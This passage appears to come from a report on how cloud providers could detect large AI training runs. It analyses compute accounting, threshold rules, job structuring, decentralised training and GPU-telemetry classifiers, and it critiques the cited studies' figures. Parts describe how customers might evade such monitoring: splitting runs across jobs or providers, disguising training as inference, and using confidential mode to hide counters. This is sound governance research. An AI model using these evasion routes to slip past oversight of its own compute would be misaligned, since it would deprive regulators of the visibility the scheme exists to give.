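In August 2025, confidential mode was poorly suited to large training runs. According to NVIDIA's release notes, it supported one GPU per confidential virtual machine, or eight in a separate Hopper mode that left traffic between the GPUs unencrypted. Neither mode supported GPUDirect RDMA, which large training clusters rely on heavily to exchange data between GPUs in different servers without passing it through the main processors. NVIDIA called the one-GPU limit temporary, and Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper from the same month already described an encrypted eight-GPU mode for the newer Blackwell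 generation.

Confidential mode hinders inference less than training. NVIDIA reports minimal loss of performance when serving the language model Qwen 3.5 in this mode on Blackwell. A chatbot company can therefore have good reasons to use it, so a provider could not treat missing counters as a sign of hidden training. In August 2025, a provider might have taken use of the mode as weak evidence that a customer was not training one very large model, but this will no longer hold as NVIDIA removes the mode's limits.

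Heim and colleagues also see confidential computing as a way for customers to prove facts about their jobs without revealing code or data, though this requires the customers' cooperation.

### What cloud companies already infer

Cloud companies had commercial reasons to guess what their customers were running well before anyone proposed using such guesses to enforce AI rules. *Resource Central* (Cortez, Bonde and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for Microsoft's Azure cloud that collects readings from virtual machines and predicts how later ones will behave, such as how long they will last and how much of the processor they will use.

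The system also sorts virtual machines by whether their processor use follows a daily pattern. A machine that is busy every day and quiet every night is probably serving people who are waiting for a reply, while one without this pattern is more likely to be doing work that can wait.

Microsoft used the predictions to put more virtual machines on a server than it could run at full load at the same time. A wrong prediction might slow down a customer's program, but it would not get the customer reported to a regulator.

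Azure's experience suggests that a provider can learn something about a job's purpose from its load alone. This would help with some AI work, since a popular chatbot's load is likely to follow a daily rhythm and a long training run's is not. But bulk inference can also run at a constant rate, so a steady load does not prove training. Cortez and colleagues also found that past behaviour predicted future behaviour well. This is useful for planning capacity, but a regulator would be most interested in customers whose behaviour changes, such as one who starts training after a year of serving a chatbot.

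Providers would still like to know more than they can infer. *Workload Intelligence* (2024) describes cloud workloads as "essentially opaque" to the platform and proposes that customers tell the provider what their jobs need, for instance whether those jobs can tolerate delay. The provider could then use its machines more efficiently and cut prices by an estimated 48.8% on average. A discount might also persuade honest customers to declare what their AI workloads are, but it would not make false declarations easier to detect.

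Google's detector for cryptocurrency mining is closer to policing what runs on a machine. It scans each virtual machine from the hypervisor, once when the machine starts and every 30 minutes afterwards. According to Google Cloud, the detector examines the names of running applications, how much processor time each uses, the processor's performance counters, and information from memory about the programs themselves. The detector compares this information with fingerprints and patterns from known mining software.

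When the detector finds a match, Google issues a high-severity warning in the customer's security console and recommends fixing the problem immediately. The warning can help the customer, since an intruder may be mining at their expense. Google first offered the detector as an opt-in service, as Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* explains. It is now on by default for customers who pay for the premium security package, but they can turn it off.

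The detector is a limited precedent for AI oversight because it reads memory, which workload classification is supposed to avoid, and looks for programs that Google already knows. It would have no fingerprint for a developer's private training code. Google also cannot use it on confidential virtual machines, so customers can already avoid this kind of scan by choosing one.

### Privacy and contracts

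Readings can be sensitive even if the provider never opens the code or data. NVIDIA turned off its performance counters for this reason. Heim and colleagues note that traffic patterns between chips depend on how a developer divided the model among them. They also cite classifiers that used server-level readings to distinguish AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. A provider might therefore learn something about a model's design, as well as when its training began and how large it was. Developers may consider all of this a trade secret, especially if the provider builds competing models.

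Data-protection law affects identity records most. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, such as names and login histories. It would not usually cover the temperature of a GPU rented by a company, unless the provider's logs linked the reading to the employee who started the job. A provider needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. A provider that collected login records to prevent fraud could not assume that it may also use them to check compliance with AI rules.

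Sending such records to another country's government is harder still. The European Court of Justice has struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States. Heim and colleagues expected similar trouble if US providers had to report on European customers. They suggested that a provider could report to the government of an allied country where the customer is based, and that this government could share some of the information with the United States.

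Contracts are likely to matter more for readings from machines. Heim and colleagues thought that a provider's terms of service should state clearly how it collects, stores and uses these readings, and that this would probably not require a large change to existing policies. They were more cautious about performance counters, because providers don't usually record them for individual customers.

### Whether providers should monitor at all

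One argument for monitoring is that governments already require similar checks elsewhere. Banks have duties under money-laundering law, airlines must check their passengers' identities, and cloud companies must detect and report child sexual abuse material. Without such a check on AI training, regulators depend largely on what developers choose to report. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that a developer may feel it has to break the rules if it suspects its rivals of doing so, and that reliable evidence of compliance would reduce that pressure.

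O'Gara and colleagues also recognise the main objection, that governments could use oversight tools for surveillance and to suppress legitimate activity. The worry is plausible. Heim and colleagues point to a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to help with intelligence work, and note that in 2022 the US government used surveillance powers to order Microsoft to open at least 42,000 accounts. A list of who is training large models would interest intelligence services. Heavy monitoring might also drive customers to countries with laxer rules, and small providers could struggle with the cost.

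The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal drew criticism over privacy and competitiveness, partly because it would have required identity checks on every foreign customer, however little computing they rented. Heim and colleagues want to concentrate instead on the few customers with enough chips to train the largest models. They suggest that spot checks may be enough for less risky work, with continuous monitoring for riskier work.

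The case for using billing records is strong because the provider needs them anyway and they reveal little about a model's design. Continuous readings from inside the server are harder to justify because they reveal more and the provider may not already collect them. The chatbot company's provider could start by comparing the company's declaration with the number of chips it booked, and ask for an explanation or take closer readings only if the two were inconsistent.

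## Sorting jobs by hardware booked and computing used

Compute accounting starts with the most computing a customer could do on the hardware it booked, which a provider can calculate from its own invoices. If that maximum is above a rule's threshold, the provider has to estimate how much of the booked capacity the customer used, and then find out what the customer used it for.

### From chips to operations

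The ceiling is a simple multiplication:

*maximum operations = accelerators × peak operations per second × seconds*

No chip runs at its peak rate for months, because it spends part of the time waiting for data, for other chips or for repairs. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the chip achieves, and it turns the ceiling into an estimate:

*estimated operations = accelerators × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation*

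*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that cloud providers do this calculation for each large customer as part of audits for BIS. The provider would add up the customer's jobs, check the total against the accelerator-hours billed, and report twice a year. If it could not measure utilisation, it would apply a default figure to the billed hours or estimate utilisation from power draw, which is an uncertain guide.

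Suppose the company's 4,000 chips are H100s. Each has a peak rate of about 989 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic, the rate used to calculate its score under the BIS rule. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the chips could perform at most about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in that time. At 34% utilisation, the estimate is about 1.05 × 10^25.

That is barely above the EU's threshold of 10^25. At 32% utilisation the company would be under it, so a provider relying on a default figure would in effect decide whether the company crossed the threshold by choosing that default. Baker and colleagues put utilisation anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and how well the software is written.

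The ceiling also depends on which number format is assumed. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and some developers train with 8-bit numbers, so a ceiling that holds for both formats is about 6.2 × 10^25 operations.

### Bookings and measurements

Heim and colleagues call an estimate from bookings "theoretical" and one from readings "empirical". A provider can always make the theoretical estimate from its billing records. China's national statistics are similar. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), operators there report their theoretical peak capacity every quarter, and inspectors visit at least a tenth of machine rooms. The government can't tell from these figures how much of a region's computing capacity was actually used.

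For an empirical estimate, the provider might read the counters that tally instructions inside each chip, or measure how fast data moves in and out of the chip's memory. These measurements remove most of the guesswork about utilisation. But NVIDIA's confidential mode turns the counters off, and a provider would then have to rely on bookings or on measurements from outside the machine.

A measured total is still only an upper limit on the computing any one job used, as Heim and colleagues point out, because the provider doesn't know whether every operation contributed to that job. For example, the chips may have run ten small experiments and one large training run in the same month.

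A counter can also give a higher figure than an honest developer would. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculating them when the backward pass needs them. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish the operations a chip performs from the smaller number the model requires. If the developer repeats the entire forward pass, the chip performs eight operations per weight per token instead of six, so the counter would read a third higher than the developer's calculation. A provider and a developer comparing totals would first need to agree on which kind of operation to count.

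### How many chips make 10^26 operations

Heim and colleagues also ran the calculation in reverse, to find how large a customer would have to be to reach the threshold in Executive Order 14110. They estimated that 10^26 operations in 90 days, at 34% utilisation, would take around 60,000 H100s. With the 16-bit peak rate, the formula gives a much smaller number:

1. At 34% of 989 teraFLOP/s, one H100 performs about 3.36 × 10^14 operations per second.
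2. Over 7.776 million seconds, it performs about 2.61 × 10^21.
3. Dividing 10^26 by 2.61 × 10^21 gives about 38,000 chips.

Heim and colleagues did not report the peak rate they used. Their count of 60,000 chips implies either a peak of about 630 teraFLOP/s or a utilisation of 22% at the full 989. Even the slower H100 that NVIDIA sells on a plug-in card, rated at about 756 teraFLOP/s, would lower the count to about 50,000. A provider that used 60,000 chips as its threshold would ignore a customer with 40,000, who could pass 10^26 operations in less than 90 days.

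Newer chips lower the count further. NVIDIA rates each GPU in its GB200 racks at about 2,500 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the same calculation gives about 15,000 GPUs, or 210 racks.

| Chip and arithmetic | Peak rate (teraFLOP/s) | Chips for 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34% |
|---|---|---|
| Rate implied by Heim and colleagues' figure | 630 | 60,000 |
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 38,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 19,000 |
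| GB200, 16-bit | 2,500 | 15,000 |
| GB200, 8-bit | 5,000 | 7,600 |

A trigger written as a number of chips would go out of date with each generation of hardware. One written in operations per second would last longer, although the provider would still have to choose a numerical precision.

A domestic provider can take the peak rate from the manufacturer's data sheet, but an outside verifier may not be able to trust that figure if the country under scrutiny designs the chips and has a reason to understate their speed. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing an unfamiliar chip with known ones, or taking samples apart and scanning them.

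### Making the declared jobs add up

Baker and colleagues use "compute accounting" in a more demanding sense. They want the Verifier to compare all the computing a data centre could have done with the jobs its owner has declared. If the declared jobs account for nearly all the chip-hours, too few were left for a large undeclared job.

One of their methods estimates the chip-hours that the declared jobs needed by dividing the jobs' total operations by the number a chip can perform in an hour at good utilisation. Suppose the company declares a training run of 10^25 operations on its 4,000 H100s, which were available for a total of 8.64 million chip-hours over the 90 days. If the Verifier assumes 34% utilisation, the run accounts for about 8.3 million of these hours, or 96%. At 50%, it accounts for only 5.6 million, and the company has to explain how its chips were used for the other three million.

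Baker and colleagues recommend assuming high utilisation, since a low assumption could let developers hide undeclared work. Honest developers with inefficient software would then appear to have unaccounted-for hours, and would need to show that their chips had simply run slowly.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that the hardware produce a receipt for each job as evidence. A developer who wanted to prove that it had not trained a model above some threshold would present receipts for everything its data centres had run. The receipts would have to show that no job contributed to such a model and that the total matched the data centres' capacity. This would be firmer evidence than utilisation estimates, but it requires trustworthy security hardware in the chips.

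### A rule based on three thresholds

A cloud provider usually has neither receipts nor a full set of declarations. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a rule that a provider could apply with information it mostly has already. Fist was also one of the authors of *Governing Through the Cloud*, and the rule builds on that paper's inventory of what providers can measure. It works as follows:

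1. The provider identifies the customer and asks what the job is. If the customer declares training, the provider labels the job "training" and goes no further.
2. For any other job, the provider works out the total operations the hardware could perform, the operations per second, and the bandwidth between servers.
3. If all three figures reach their thresholds, the provider labels the job "training".
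4. If only one or two do, the label is "potentially training", and the provider or a regulator may inspect further.
5. If none do, the label is "non-training".

Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of about 10^24 for total operations. A customer could divide one large run into several jobs that each fell below the executive order's threshold of 10^26. With a per-job threshold a hundred times lower, the customer would have to split a 10^26 run into more than a hundred jobs to keep each one below it. A provider applying the EU's threshold of 10^25 would need a per-job threshold of 10^23 for the same margin.

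Seferis and Fist base the threshold for operations per second on how long developers would be willing to spend on a training run. Large runs usually take about 100 days, and the two assume that nobody would spend more than about 18 months on one. They consider a run of three years or more effectively safe, because the developer would have fallen so far behind by the end. The threshold should therefore be low enough that training a frontier model below it would take three to four years. For a run of 10^26 operations over three years, this is about 10^18 operations per second, the combined peak of roughly 1,070 H100s.

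For bandwidth they propose a figure similar to that of the best connections between GPUs, because ordinary training exchanges gradients at every step.

### What the rule can establish

Seferis and Fist's main argument for the rule is that disguising a training job does not reduce the operations and bandwidth the training needs. A customer can add other activity to make the job look like something else, but if the training exceeds the thresholds, it will still exceed them. This makes the rule harder to fool than a classifier that has learned what training usually looks like.

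The argument is strongest for total operations. Training a given model with a given method takes a minimum number of operations, and the provider bases its figure on the chips it assigned, so the customer cannot falsify it. But methods improve, so Seferis and Fist want experts to revisit the thresholds regularly. They cite estimates that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by about two-thirds each year. Bandwidth is a weaker indicator, because developers have found ways to train with far less communication between machines.

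A more serious problem is that the rule can mislabel honest customers' jobs. The company with 4,000 H100s could perform 3.1 × 10^25 operations in its 90 days, about 31 times the threshold for total operations. Its chips could perform about 4 × 10^18 operations per second, nearly four times the threshold for speed. Providers build their clusters with fast networks, and the company may well need one, since the largest models don't fit on a single server. The provider would label the job "training" even if the company had truthfully declared that it was running a chatbot, because a declaration of inference doesn't affect the result.

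Any large enough inference service would get the same label. Among customers of this size, the rule would flag all training and all inference, so its detection rate and false-alarm rate would both be 100%. The provider can use the rule to learn what a customer could have done with the hardware, but needs other evidence to learn what the customer did.

The label "potentially training" is also very broad, since meeting any one threshold is enough. Two servers with a fast enough connection would qualify on bandwidth alone, although together they might hold only eight GPUs.

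Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because, they argue, few customers can afford frontier training and an unnecessary inspection does less harm than a missed training run. That may be reasonable if the inspection is a phone call and a closer look at some readings. It would be harder to defend if a flag led directly to a report to a regulator, the outcome that worried Heim and colleagues.

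The rule is more useful for clearing customers. A customer whose bookings fall below all three thresholds could not have carried out a frontier training run alone in a practical length of time. The provider can exempt these customers from closer monitoring, which should also reduce the scheme's intrusion on customers' privacy.

### Adding up split jobs

This way of clearing a customer is reliable only if the provider can see the whole job. Seferis and Fist borrow the term "structuring" from finance, where it means breaking a large payment into small ones to avoid a reporting requirement. Customers can split up computing jobs in a similar way, though many do so for ordinary reasons such as price, electricity supply or availability.

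Their second procedure adds the pieces back together. For each customer, the provider collects every job that might be training and examines all the periods in which such jobs ran:

1. It adds up the operations of jobs that ran one after another, since each might have continued training the model from the job before.
2. It adds up the operations of jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, since they might have been training copies of one model.
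3. It adds up combinations of both.

The provider marks the customer for inspection if any of these totals reaches the legal threshold of 10^26, or if the combined operations per second are high enough. The lower threshold of 10^24 applies to individual jobs.

The speed test prevents a customer from gaining anything by splitting a run into consecutive jobs, because the chips must still work just as fast. But an inference service on more than about 1,070 H100s fails the same test on its first day. Even without the speed test, the chatbot company would reach 10^26 operations on paper after renewing its contract for about ten months.

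If simultaneous jobs exchange a lot of data, that is some evidence that they are connected. Seferis and Fist would estimate the limit by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of weight updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude to be safe. For example, a model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Sending it once for each of 100,000 updates would transfer 80 petabytes, and a thousandth of that is 80 terabytes. Two sites training one model in the standard way would exchange far more. But a company that copied its finished model between two sites 100 times would also reach the limit, so a provider would have to look at the timing of the transfers as well as their volume.

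Heim and colleagues expect a provider to have little trouble adding up jobs in its own data centres. Jobs spread across several providers are much harder, because each company sees only its own part. To combine the parts, the providers would have to share at least:

- an identifier for the customer that is the same at every provider
- the start and end of each job
- the number and type of chips
- how much data the job exchanged with other clusters, and which ones

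Providers could share these details with each other or send them to a central body. Seferis and Fist suggest using coded identifiers so that providers need not exchange customers' names. The codes depend on reliable identity checks, without which two subsidiaries of one company would appear to be unrelated customers.

Avellar and Grunewald compare such a system to the way financial institutions share signs of fraud. However, their audits would happen only twice a year, so a 90-day training run could begin and end between two reports, and the audit would document a violation only after the model was finished. Heim and colleagues add that competition law may restrict what rival providers can tell each other about training runs.

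They also doubted that splitting a run between providers would be practical. A new generation of models typically takes about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is slightly above today's largest models, a developer of the next generation would need more than ten providers to keep each provider's share below the threshold. This argument works for a run far above the threshold, but not for one just over it. A run of 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU's threshold, could be split among three providers with each share below 10^25.

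### Training over slow connections

A split run is practical only if its separate parts can train one model well enough over ordinary connections. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call training distributed if one organisation coordinates it across distant data centres, and decentralised if many contributors supply the machines and nobody is in charge.

Both depend on exchanging updates less often than at every training step. DiLoCo, a method researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, trains each copy of the model separately for many steps and then combines the changes in the weights. Scher and Thiergart cite an early test on a model with 150 million weights, in which exchanging updates every 500 steps gave results similar to standard training.

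If the copies go too long without contact, the model suffers. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that in tests over very slow links, waiting 1,000 steps between exchanges instead of 100 raised utilisation from 36% to 85%. But the model became much worse at predicting text, with perplexity, a measure of error, rising from 18.65 to 28.17.

By mid-2025, several start-ups had trained models of around 10 billion weights on GPUs on different continents. Training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, used up to 112 H100s. Kryś and colleagues noted that the models did worse on standard tests than others of similar size. They thought it unclear how much this reflected the method's potential, since the developers had mainly wanted to show that such training was possible. Large companies were meanwhile training models across their own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

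The largest decentralised run described so far came in March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, with participants free to join and leave. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6% and 84.3%. The result was respectable, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the best models of 2026 were well ahead of both.

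At six operations per weight per token, all the participants' work on the run added up to about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Even this total is less than half of Seferis and Fist's threshold for a single job. It would fall in the monitored range of the treaty Scher and colleagues proposed, but a run of 10^26 operations would be about 210 times larger.

Seferis and Fist doubted that low-communication training would scale, because the experiments they knew of involved models of up to a billion weights. Covenant-72B weakens that argument. They also argued that a provider would still notice the data if a developer cut communication a thousandfold. Lidin and colleagues' participants exchanged updates only every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of more than 146, so each sent roughly 4,400 times less data than if it had sent full updates at every step. To detect runs like this, a provider would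 need a lower limit on data exchange than the 80 terabytes in the example above, so it would also flag a larger number of ordinary file transfers. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their procedure would fail if the parts of a run could train almost independently, and suggest that providers might then need attestation from the hardware.

Google's work in 2026 brought the same methods closer to commercial training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports results matching standard training for models of up to 9 billion weights. In a test at 5 billion weights, the method used about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Such a run would be fairly easy to notice from its traffic, because a 2-gigabit-per-second connection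 in constant use carries more than 21 terabytes a day, or more than 80 terabytes in four days.

Adding up a run's operations is harder when the run mixes types of chip or changes size. The Google researchers combined two types of chip in one run, so a verifier would have to calculate each group's operations from its own peak rate. In another experiment they added spare machines as they became available, going from four groups of chips to as many as 16 and back. Multiplying the largest number of chips by the length of the run would greatly overstate the total, so a verifier would need to know when each group joined and left.

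The biggest future runs across several sites will probably belong to single companies. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it predicts that developers will build sites of several gigawatts first. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that splitting a run is attractive because it is easier to find one gigawatt in each of ten places than ten gigawatts in one. A verifier could work out the total size of such a run more easily than that of Covenant-72B, because one company would hold the records for every site. But if that company were also the developer, the verifier would need a way to check its records.

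## Readings from the accelerators

A provider can check the accelerators' readings, such as power draw and memory use, to find out what the company's 4,000 chips were doing. Researchers were already using these readings to identify jobs in 2022, though to answer a different question.

### Naming the neural network

The best-known early data came from the MIT Supercloud research cluster. Its operators published more than two terabytes of monitoring logs and based a public competition on them. *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (Gadepally, Angelides and colleagues, 2022) lists the competition's aims as saving energy, scheduling jobs better, using hardware more efficiently and spotting policy violations.

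Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe the job-identification part of the challenge in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. They ran 3,430 jobs themselves and labelled each one with the neural network it was training. The labels covered 26 variants from ten families of network, such as the image classifier ResNet and the language model BERT. Contestants' programs had to name the variant from about a minute of seven readings for each GPU: how busy the processor and the memory were, the amounts of free and used memory, two temperatures, and power draw.

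The best of Tang and colleagues' own methods classified jobs correctly 93% of the time, using a minute of readings from the middle of each job. It reduced each minute to 28 numbers describing how much each reading varied and how closely each pair of readings varied together. With the first minute, no method did better than about 83%, possibly because loading data looks much the same whatever network the job goes on to train. A provider would therefore get more accurate results by checking a job once it is well under way.

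Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, then used readings from the whole job instead of one minute of it. They cut each job's readings into 100 or 1,000 windows, took the average or the spread of each window, and reached an accuracy of more than 95%. They report an improvement of five percentage points over the older method, which reached 90% when they ran it. Compared with the 93% that Tang and colleagues had reported, the improvement was closer to two points.

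Heim and colleagues cited this 95% figure in 2024 as a sign that workload classification was feasible. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every labelled job was a training job. The classifiers learned to tell ResNet from BERT, which is impressive with 26 possible answers, but their data included no inference jobs to compare with training.

The test may also have been too easy. A job that runs on several GPUs produces a very similar set of readings from each, and the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 sets. Weiss and colleagues split these sets at random into training and test data, and they do not mention keeping sets from the same job together. If the classifier was trained on readings from one GPU and tested on readings from another in the same job, it only had to recognise a job from its training data.

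Heim and colleagues had three doubts of their own about whether such results would carry over to a commercial cloud:

- Researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use.
- The experiments covered few types and sizes of hardware. The Supercloud jobs, for instance, all ran on one GPU model, NVIDIA's V100.
- Even a 5% error rate might be too high.

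### From nine readings to a probability

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari largely addressed the second doubt by running training, inference and other work on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card with 6 gigabytes of memory to the B200, a data-centre chip with 192 gigabytes. The first doubt still applies because they, too, ran all the jobs themselves.

Their method has four steps:

1. NVIDIA's management software takes nine readings from each GPU once a second. They are the activity of the processor and of the memory, the amount of memory in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the data sent and received over the link to the rest of the server.
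2. The program cuts the readings into overlapping windows. In the main test each window lasted 30 seconds, and a new one began every 15 seconds.
3. It converts each window into 166 numbers, called features.
4. A classifier uses the features to estimate the probability that the job is training.

Most of the features (117 of 166) are ordinary statistics. Some describe the level of a reading, such as its average or maximum, and others describe how much it varied. Another 15 compare processor activity, power and memory use with their values 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds earlier, which helps detect a repeating cycle. The rest include measures of how readings relate to each other, such as whether power and memory use rise and fall together, and measures of how a job uses memory, such as how soon its memory use levels off.

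The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Each tree sorts a window through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether average power was above a certain value, and the forest combines the results into a probability. Rahman and Tajdari also tried logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each feature. It was 89.8% accurate, compared with 98.2% for the forest. The difference suggests that combinations of features matter more than any single feature.

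The two researchers also tested whether arithmetic intensity alone could distinguish training from inference. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. Of 286 ways of running inference on an H100, 101 fell inside the range typical of training. When a language model processes a long prompt, its arithmetic intensity is almost the same as in training. Any rule based on this measure alone would therefore raise many false alarms, so the classifier also has to use how the readings change over time.

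Readings taken once a second limit what the classifier can learn from those changes. They reliably show a cycle only if it lasts more than two seconds, and a small model may complete several training steps in that time. A step of Megatron-Turing NLG, by contrast, took 44 seconds, so a 30-second window would not contain a whole one. In practice, window length made little difference to accuracy, which was 98.15% with five-second windows and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes. The classifier therefore probably depends less on recognising complete training steps than the theory of the training cycle suggests.

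For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari classify jobs in two steps. One forest uses all the features to decide whether a job is AI work, because memory use and power levels are good clues to that. If it is, a second forest separates training from inference using only the pattern of the readings, not their absolute levels. A power draw of 400 watts might be close to the maximum for one GPU and moderate for another, so a classifier that relied on levels could learn the characteristics of particular chips.

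Neither forest separates pre-training from fine-tuning, because the training examples included both under the same label. A provider applying a rule with a separate limit for fine-tuning would need other evidence to decide which limit applied.

### What the 98.2% covers

The dataset contains 1,404 runs.

| Class | Runs | What they included |
|---|---|---|
| Training, not disguised | 446 | 180 runs of ordinary training of smaller models, 72 with copies of a model on several GPUs, 152 with models of 7 to 70 billion weights divided between GPUs, 42 of a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA |
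| Training, disguised | 421 | Jobs altered to resemble inference or non-AI work |
| Inference | 352 | 264 runs of language models, 49 of image classifiers, 39 of other models such as speech recognition |
| Other | 185 | 65 scientific computing runs, 36 of cryptocurrency mining, 36 of rendering or video processing, 34 with the GPU idle, 14 miscellaneous |

In the main test, the classifier was 98.2% accurate, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. At least 413 of the 1,396 runs tested must have been disguised training, because only 983 of the 1,404 runs were undisguised. Rahman and Tajdari are therefore wrong to present this result as a baseline without disguised jobs.

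The test behind the 98.9% included disguised jobs, so it was harder than the description suggests, but the classifier had learned from other runs with the same disguises. When it had no examples of a disguise, its detection rate was sometimes as low as 43%.

The two researchers divided their data in a way that fixed the weakness in the Supercloud experiments. They used grouped cross-validation, splitting the runs into five groups, training the classifier on four and testing it on the fifth, and repeating this until every group had served as the test. All the windows from one run stayed in the same group, so the classifier was never tested on a run it had trained on.

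However, they ran most programs several times, so the classifier could still learn from one run of GPT-2 and then classify another. A customer's private code would be unfamiliar. The closest test of that situation left out all runs of one undisguised workload at a time and trained the classifier on the other undisguised workloads. Average accuracy on the workload left out was 97.6%, which is only slightly worse and probably more relevant to a provider monitoring unknown customers. But the programs tested mostly came from well-known public models.

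When Rahman and Tajdari considered only undisguised jobs, a classifier trained on all nine GPU models made no mistakes on new runs. Yet in the main test, 3.06% of inference and other non-training jobs caused false alarms, even though none of them were disguised. One possible explanation is that examples of training disguised as inference made the classifier more likely to mistake real inference for training. If so, a provider that trains its classifier to catch disguised training should expect more false alarms about honest customers.

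The 98.2% is also a share of 30-second windows, not of whole jobs. Over 90 days, a single chip produces 259,200 windows, even without overlaps. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06% per window, the chatbot company would trigger about 7,900 false flags per chip. No provider would act on a single window. A provider might require most of the windows in a day to look like training, which would remove errors scattered at random. That rule would not help if the classifier consistently mistook one kind of inference for training, because nearly every window from such a job would be misclassified.

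Rahman and Tajdari list services that answer many users at once among the workloads they did not test. This is the kind of inference that matters most here, because the company with 4,000 chips says it is running such a service. Serving many users at once keeps chips busier than answering a single request at a time, so the readings may look more like training. The 3.06% figure comes partly from much easier cases, such as idle GPUs, and could be higher or lower for a real chatbot.

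### New GPU models

A provider buys new chips every year or two and would rather not build a new classifier each time. To test whether a classifier works on chips it wasn't trained on, Rahman and Tajdari trained one on eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, leaving out each model in turn. Accuracy was 100% for every model except the B200, for which their paper gives both 99.4% and 99.8%.

These results appear to cover only undisguised jobs. They show that the classifier can handle an unfamiliar chip, but not that it can handle an unfamiliar chip running an unfamiliar program, because the other eight GPU models had run many of the same workloads. In most cases, the data still included a chip closely related to the missing one. For example, when the B200 was left out, two consumer cards from the same Blackwell generation remained. The one real exception was the laptop card, the only GPU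 of its generation in the collection, and the classifier was right about its workloads too.

Training on a single GPU model worked much less well. A classifier trained on one data-centre chip was usually more than 90% accurate on another, but one trained on a consumer card was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. This is probably because the readings are at different levels on the two kinds of chip. For example, a job that fills the memory of a 6-gigabyte laptop card would take up about 3% of a B200's.

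Rahman and Tajdari dismiss this failure as irrelevant to governance, because a regulator could collect data from many kinds of chip. That seems fair for NVIDIA hardware. But the failure suggests that researchers who can only afford consumer cards should be careful about applying their results to data centres.

The larger gap is that all nine models came from NVIDIA. The researchers tested no Google TPUs, Amazon Trainium chips, or accelerators from AMD or Huawei, all of which also run a lot of AI work. Readings with the same name may measure different things on different makers' chips. NVIDIA warns users of its AI Perf benchmarking tool not to compare readings from its own and AMD's GPUs without first checking the workload, how the software collects the readings, and how each maker defines them. A verifier in a country that relies on Huawei chips would probably have to gather its own examples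 from scratch.

### From eight GPUs to tens of thousands

Nobody has published a comparable test on the tens of thousands of chips that a frontier training run needs. Rahman and Tajdari ran each test on a single server with at most eight GPUs. The largest model they trained had about 70 billion weights, although they ran inference on one with 671 billion.

The experiments took about 117 GPU-hours in total, which the company's 4,000 chips would complete in under two minutes. The average run lasted less than three minutes, whereas a real training run lasts months, with pauses to save the model, replace failed machines and test progress. A classifier would need to recognise the job despite these interruptions.

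Chips in a larger cluster may also look less busy than chips in a small test. When a model is too big for one server, developers divide it between many, and a chip may spend part of each step waiting for results from another server. The experiments did not include the slower networks that connect servers.

The two researchers expect large training runs to remain recognisable because the chips have to communicate so much. They may be right, and a run's size could also make it easier for the provider to recognise. In standard training, thousands of chips should speed up and slow down together because they exchange gradients at every step, whereas chips running separate copies of a chatbot don't need to stay in step. A provider could look for this pattern by comparing readings from the whole cluster, which can't be done with only eight GPUs, but no one has yet measured how much accuracy this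 would add.

Heim and colleagues had suggested that providers close this gap themselves. A provider would list its hardware configurations that are big enough to train a frontier model, of which there may be only a few. It would then run known jobs on each, collect the readings and train a classifier for that hardware. Providers with similar machines could share their data. In daily use, the provider would compare the classifier's result with the customer's declaration and investigate if the two did not match or the classifier's confidence was low.

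This plan is sensible because the transfer results show that a classifier works best on hardware similar to what it was trained on. The main expense is collecting examples. A company that trains its own large models already has months of readings from real training runs. A provider that only rents out machines would have to set aside thousands of chips for test jobs or persuade customers to let it use their jobs.

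### Measuring the size of a model

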